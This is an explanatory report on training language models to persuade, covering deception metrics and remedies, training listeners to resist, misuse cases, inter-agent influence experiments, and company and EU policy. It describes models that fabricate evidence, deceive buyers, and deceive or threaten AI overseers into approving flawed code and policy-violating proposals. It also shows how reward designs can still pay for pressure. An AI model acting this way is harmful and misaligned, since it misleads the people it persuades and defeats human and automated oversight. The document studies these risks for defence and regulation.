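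The table shows results for sellers based on a Llama model with eight billion parameters. KTO is a training method that learns from examples labelled as good or bad. The deception score is belief misalignment rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Seller | Task reward | Deception score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarded for success only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
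| KTO, rewarded for success and low deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, rewarded for low deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The PPO-trained seller's deception score was 77.6% lower than the chat version's. That percentage depends on where the scale's zero lies. If the rescaling is linear, a score of 0.5 means the conversation left the buyer's beliefs as accurate as before. The chat version would then have been roughly neutral on average, and the trained seller would have made buyers considerably better informed.

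Abdulhai and colleagues say that this did not significantly reduce performance, yet the task reward was about a quarter lower. Honesty may not explain the drop, because the seller trained only to succeed did no better. Something else about the training apparently made the sellers less effective. The experiment therefore does not show how much performance a capable persuader would lose by being honest. Moreover, the PPO-trained seller was rewarded for avoiding deception, not for persuading.

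Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues gave the best balance, halving the deception score with almost no loss of task reward. This fits Wei and colleagues' results, in which honest examples helped until the persuaders were trained on belief change. Here, no training on belief change followed the fine-tuning to undo its benefit.

Telling a model to be honest had inconsistent effects. With the instruction, Gemma 2 27B's deception score fell from 0.48 to 0.33, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's rose from 0.67 to 0.75.

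A check of this kind suits a sales agent, whose employer can supply a list of facts about the product. It would be much harder to apply to an argument about the minimum wage, where the truth is disputed. A fact-checker could still verify individual statistics, but that would not show whether the persuadee's overall opinion had become more accurate. A seller who told the truth but shamed the buyer into attending would also score well.

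### Asking whether the persuadee feels pressured

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* suggests a remedy for pressure, although its experiments do not include it. "Yes" favours the persuader on all three of PROBE-RPO's questions, but a fourth could ask whether the persuadee feels pressured. With sₖ for the score on question k and K for the number of questions, the belief score becomes

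B = (σ₁s₁ + σ₂s₂ + … + σ_K s_K) / K

where σ is 1 for a question on which "Yes" favours the persuader and −1 for the question about pressure. The process reward is still half the change in B, so the persuader loses reward when pressure rises and regains it when pressure falls.

This would be a weak deterrent at the usual settings. If the answer about pressure changed from a certain "No" to a certain "Yes" and the other three answers stayed the same, B would fall by 0.5 and the process reward would be −0.25. The weight of 0.5 reduces this to −0.125. Before the algorithm rescales the final rewards, an acceptance scores 4 points more than an undecided ending. A persuader would therefore gain from applying pressure even if doing so raised the chance of acceptance only slightly.

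The persuader would also receive no net penalty for pressure it later relieved, because the changes cancel out. For example, a salesperson could frighten a customer in the third turn and reassure them in the fifth. Penalizing the level of pressure at each turn, rather than the change, would fix this.

The question would do little against fabrication, because a persuadee can believe a forged document without feeling pressured. The paper also suggests having a separate model screen each message against a written policy on manipulation. That could address both problems, but it would raise the same questions as Wei and colleagues' auditor.

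### Training the listener to resist

All these remedies act on the persuader. If false arguments did not work on the persuadee, a reward for belief change would no longer encourage the persuader to use them. Making models more resistant to such arguments would also protect them when they talk to persuaders in ordinary use, but it would not protect people.

Prosecutors fabricated more against the stubborn juror than against the neutral one, so making the persuadee harder to convince is not enough. A useful persuadee has to reject false arguments and still accept sound ones.

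Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to do both. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn, so that each discussion branched like a tree. Each reply received the score

score = 1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all the replies that follow directly from it

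In one example, one model suggests Paul McCartney and the other replies that the answer is definitely Shirley Bassey. This reply scores 3 because it is correct and two correct replies follow. If the model had given in and its reply had led only to wrong answers, the reply would have scored 0.

The researchers paired replies to the same message and trained models to prefer the one with the higher score, with equal numbers of pairs that called for resisting and for accepting. They used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which minimises the average of

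−log σ(β × (log[π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − log[π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)]))

Here w is the preferred reply, l the other reply, x the conversation so far, and σ a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. As in IPO, the loss falls when the model favours w over l more than it did at the start. DPO sets no target for this shift, so a larger shift always lowers the loss further.

The table shows how often Llama 3.1-70B gave the right answer when the other speaker argued for a wrong one and when the other speaker corrected it.

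| Training | Against a false argument | After a sound correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only to resist made the model stubborn without improving its resistance in this test. In some runs, the model learned to refuse to answer. Simply asking "Are you sure?" reduced the original model's accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the balanced version's accuracy stayed at about 73%.

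Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined how a smaller balanced model decided whether to change its answer. The decision depended mainly on the probabilities the model itself assigned to the two answers, which alone predicted it about 96% of the time. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. This rule is sensible, but it works only where the model has relevant knowledge, so it would not help a juror decide whether a confession is in Gutteridge's handwriting.

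### Where balanced training falls short

A later experiment shows the importance of knowledge more clearly. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) used a method they call Holistic DPO to train Llama 3.1-8B to resist false arguments and accept corrections. They used multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and safety, and each safety question had only one safe answer. After the model answered, it read three messages arguing for a different answer. These messages were misleading if its first answer was right and corrective if it was wrong.

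| Training | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Prompt advising caution | 94.8% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Resisting only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Holistic DPO | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Before training, the model accepted almost any argument on knowledge questions. Holistic DPO changed this only slightly, and the model still abandoned nearly three-quarters of its correct answers. It had initially answered only 37% of these questions correctly, so it often had little basis for telling a false argument from a sound correction.

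The safety results are much better. In Tan and colleagues' headline result, accuracy after misleading arguments rose from 4.2% to 76.5%. The model still accepted about as many corrections as before. But the safety questions may allow a shortcut, because a model that always picks the safest-sounding answer will resist misleading arguments and accept corrections without judging either. Training also raised accuracy before any persuasion, from 72% to 89%, as we would expect if the model had partly learned this rule.

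The open models in the study often needed no argument to change their answers. Simply repeating that another answer was correct made them abandon 76.0% of their right answers, slightly more than a logical argument did (73.4%). The prompted persuadees described earlier had the same weakness.

Fine-tuning a model on its own failures does not always help. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), Huang, Kwak and An fine-tuned models on questions where persuasion had succeeded. Robustness, which falls as persuasion turns more right answers into wrong ones, reached 98.6% for GPT-4o-mini and rose from 35.7% to 79.3% for Mistral 7B. The Llama models stayed below 14% even after training on their own failures. The score measures only resistance, so a model that rejected every correction would also score well.

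Before the fine-tuning, the six models were least robust on medical questions, averaging 18.0%, compared with 43.5% on general knowledge. Asking the models to state their confidence made them give in sooner, although Huang and colleagues had expected it to help.

Training a persuader against a more discerning listener might produce fewer lies but make the remaining ones harder to detect, unless the reward also depended on the truth. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' balanced model, for example, accepts whatever it rates as more plausible. A persuader that kept learning against it would get no reward for a crude invention, such as surveillance video from before 1914, but could still get one for a plausible false statistic.

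## Misuse, release and regulation

The remedies for manipulative argument work only if the developer wants an honest persuader. Someone who wants to deceive people can leave the remedies out, and the training costs little.

### What a training run costs

Han and colleagues trained the ToMAP persuader on four A6000 graphics cards and ran the persuadee on a fifth. The run took about 22 hours, or 111 card-hours in total, which would cost about $111 if each card rented for a dollar an hour. Reproducing ToMAP in full would cost more, because its classifier learned from conversations recorded during an earlier run with plain reinforcement learning. The researchers lacked the resources to search fully for the best settings, but they published the ones they used.

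Most of the other materials needed to train the persuader are free. The code is public, the starting models are open, and the paper includes the prompts and reward formulas. The finished persuader has only three billion parameters, so people can run it on one ordinary graphics card without any company being able to monitor the conversations.

However, a misuser with a trained persuader would still need a way to reach people, such as convincing accounts, a mailing list or a website that people trust. There is also no evidence that ToMAP works on people. It was trained to write short arguments on debate topics, which is a very different task from winning a stranger's trust over several months. A misuser could retrain it for that task, but would need a simulated persuadee that reacted like the intended victims, and existing simulations are poor at this.

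Prompting an existing model may be easier for a misuser than training one. Gemma-3-27B, an open model not trained for persuasion, did better than one of the two ToMAP persuaders against unfamiliar persuadees. A misuser with a larger graphics card could download it and write a prompt.

### Political influence, fraud and sales

The best-documented cases of misuse involve general-purpose models. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts on social media. The operator used it to write posts and to decide when each account should comment on, like or share real users' posts. In August 2025, the company described a Telegram bot, with over 10,000 monthly users, that used Claude to help people write messages for romance scams. Anthropic could discover both operations partly because they relied on a hosted model.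 It could not have monitored a small model running on the operators' own computers.

In April 2025, the moderators of ChangeMyView, the forum that supplied ToMAP's training topics, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had tried to persuade its users without their knowledge or consent. The researchers had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments over several months, using accounts that posed as people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Fact-checking the arguments would not have revealed that these personas were fabricated.

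The refusals built into open models offer limited protection. Liu and colleagues gave eight models 472 harmful persuasion tasks on six topics, with goals that included financial scams and misinformation. Most models failed to refuse consistently, and Mistral-7B accepted most tasks. Commercial models generally refused more often than open ones, although the open Qwen2.5-7B refused more often than GPT-4o. These were simulations with models from 2024, and they show whether a model will help with a scam but not whether the scam would succeed. Developers can also alter an open model to refuse less, and Dalmiere and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1 altered in this way.

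Commercial pressure is harder to document because much of it is legal and looks like ordinary selling. It also requires no bad intent. If a company trained a sales agent with an outcome-only reward, such as completed purchases, the agent could learn to invent product features without being told to, and the company might not notice until customers complained.

### Agents that influence other agents

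A persuader may not need to convince a person if another model makes the decision. Companies increasingly have one AI agent check another's work, and an agent that can persuade the checker to approve its work can bypass this safeguard.

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested this. In three of their five settings, one agent asked an overseer to approve something that the overseer had good reason to reject:

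- a business proposal that conflicted with a data-protection policy
- computer code with a security flaw
- a draft report that departed from the study plan its authors had registered in advance.

The overseer could consult the relevant policy or plan. The researchers told the first agent to win approval by one of three methods. *Persuasion* meant using arguments and framing without lies or threats, *deception* meant giving the overseer false information, and *coercion* meant threatening and imposing penalties. The researchers compared the approval rate with that of agents not told to influence the overseer.

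The table gives the increase in approvals in percentage points. The first column covers all agents that received the instruction. The second covers only those that tried the assigned method and kept to the rules, such as not lying when told to persuade.

| Method | All instructed agents | Agents that tried and kept to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Persuasion | 18.9 | 17.7 |
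| Coercion | 5.7 | 15.0 |

These figures overstate the effect of the messages themselves. An ordinary request ended with the overseer's first decision, but an agent instructed to influence the overseer could continue after a rejection, for up to four messages. If an overseer had a 5% chance of approving each time, whatever the agent wrote, four chances would raise the approval rate to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, a gain of 13.5 percentage points without any influence. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates include this effect. But it applies to all three methods, so it does not explain why deception worked better than honest persuasion.

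Coercion was the least reliable method. Most of the models that used it made explicit threats, including threats to harm a named person, but the overseers never gave the threats as their reason for approving.

The other two settings involved agents of equal standing. When two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users, deception reliably got the deceiver a better slot. Persuasion and coercion caused more negotiations to collapse, which erased most of their gains. In the last setting, two agents doing AI safety research shared a forum. Instructing one to persuade the other to change direction raised the rate of such changes by 21.4 percentage points.

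Smith and colleagues instructed their agents to influence others but did not train them to. Training could plausibly make the problem worse, since prosecutors in the Old Bailey experiments learned to fabricate evidence when rewarded only for the juror's belief. An agent rewarded for getting its code approved would have a similar incentive, even if its developers thought of the task only as programming.

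### Safeguards and open release

Han and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive models could manipulate opinion or spread misinformation. As precautions, they describe expert review to find unintended effects, a controlled release of their models, and a usage guideline that discourages malicious use. They also think users should know when an AI is trying to persuade them and be able to opt out, and they strongly discourage experiments that hide the AI's identity, as the Zurich team's did.

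These precautions work only if whoever runs the persuader cooperates. A company could build disclosure and an opt-out into its website, but a misuser who downloaded the code would have no reason to add either and could ignore the guideline. The instruction not to use unverified information is a line in the prompt, which anyone can delete.

Controlled release of the trained model is stronger in principle, because the developers can decide who receives it. The public code limits its value here, because anyone can use that code to train a similar model with about $100 of computing. The developers could take the code down, but copies would remain.

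Disclosing that a system was trained to persuade would do some good where operators are honest, because people could be more careful with it, but it would not help them check a made-up statistic.

### What the companies track

The largest AI companies publish policies that list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. The companies disagree about whether to include persuasion.

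The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached the "medium" level for persuasion, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI removed the persuasion category that month.

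Under the revised policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability only if the risk meets five conditions:

1. There is a plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the ability.
3. The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Existing tools could not already cause the same harm, on that scale or at that cost.
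5. The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI says that persuasion does not meet these criteria, but does not say which ones it fails. It probably fails mainly on severity, since a fraud that cost victims a billion dollars would still fall far below the threshold. Gradual changes in public opinion might also fail the last condition.

OpenAI manages the risk from persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company argues that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, citing its support for labelling the origin of AI-generated content as an example. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a social and regulatory issue rather than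 a core risk.

The company still studies whether models might undermine safeguards, for instance by deceiving or colluding with the systems that oversee them. Smith and colleagues tested something similar. The policy therefore still covers models that persuade their overseers, but not models that persuade voters.

OpenAI also no longer ordinarily requires additional safety measures when it fine-tunes a model it has already judged to be below its thresholds, unless it has reason to expect a significant increase in ability. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". His criticism is relevant to persuaders because a short training run can make a model more persuasive without improving its general abilities much.

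*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the policy again in August 2026, after its model Astra approached a critical level of cybersecurity ability. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google then needs a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases the model widely.

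The company calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends only moderate security for such models because it believes that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. ToMAP would be unlikely to meet the threshold, since nobody has shown that it changes people's behaviour.

Anthropic set no threshold for persuasion in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but considered persuasion too poorly understood to include in its commitments. Its usage policy does prohibit fraud and influence operations, and the two cases described earlier came from enforcing those rules.

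None of these policies applies to an outsider who trains a small open model to persuade, because each company makes commitments only about its own models and services. An outsider's model can still affect a company's release decisions. Google DeepMind may consider what other public models can already do when it judges whether a release is acceptable, so if someone released a highly manipulative open model, Google could reasonably conclude that releasing a similar model would add little risk.

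### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act applies more broadly than company policies because it binds anyone who supplies or uses an AI system in the EU. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, provided that three further conditions hold:

- The system materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
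- As a result, they make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company could break the law without intending to distort anyone's behaviour, because the ban covers systems that have this effect as well as those designed for it. The Act separately bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation in a harmful way. Both bans apply to models of any size and to open-source systems. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, which makes one of Han and colleagues' recommendations a legal duty.

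A lender could fall under the ban if it used a trained persuader that invented facts to talk people into ruinous loans. A persuader that shifted opinions about the minimum wage with a false statistic probably would not, because it is hard to show that the change in opinion led to a harmful decision. The Act also leaves room for ordinary advertising.

The bans apply to supplying and using a system, not to training one. The Act does not cover research and development before release, so a student in Europe could repeat the ToMAP run without violating it.

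The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, covers training more directly. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation in its most powerful models only a few months after it removed persuasion from its own framework.

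But these duties apply only to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller ones. An A6000 can perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, so five of them running at full speed for 22 hours would perform

5 × (1.5 × 10¹⁴) × 80,000 seconds = 6 × 10¹⁹

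This is less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Even including the original training of the three-billion-parameter model, the total would be well below it. Under current European rules, a small persuader therefore attracts regulatory attention mainly because of how someone uses it. Ordinary fraud laws also apply, whatever tool is used.

### Restricting persuaders or studying them openly

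One argument against restricting research on persuaders is that misusers already have capable models, so restrictions would change little. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tests whether leading models will try to persuade people of harmful things when asked. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, it found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including requests about mass murder. Anyone with access to such a model would have had little need to train their own persuader.

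The same tests also give reason for concern. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics, whereas in August 2025 even the most cautious model tested did so about a quarter of the time. If hosted models continue to refuse more of these requests, a small open persuader will become more useful to people whom the large companies turn away. The tests did not measure whether the attempts would have convinced anyone.

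A persuader may not succeed in every area. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with over 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers instructed a model to manipulate people in settings such as simulated investments and choices between dietary supplements. Success in one area did not predict success in another, and the model was least effective on health. A persuader trained on debate topics might therefore be of little use for selling a fraudulent investment. However, King cautions that behaviour in these controlled studies does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

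Research on manipulation can also help with defence. Google DeepMind used the tests from these studies on Gemini 3 Pro and released the materials so that others could run the same experiments. Some questions about defence can only be answered with a trained persuader. Wei and colleagues had to train persuaders that fabricated evidence before they could test their remedies.

Researchers can publish a test for manipulation, or a finding about which rewards cause it, without releasing the persuader itself. The case for withholding the trained model is strongest when it has proved effective on people or cost a great deal to train, since others could not then easily replace it. ToMAP meets neither condition, so withholding its parameters would protect people very little. The case would be stronger for a much larger persuader trained on the reactions of thousands of real people. Under the EU's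 code, its developer would have to assess the risk of manipulation only if the developer had signed the code and the model was large enough to count as a systemic risk.
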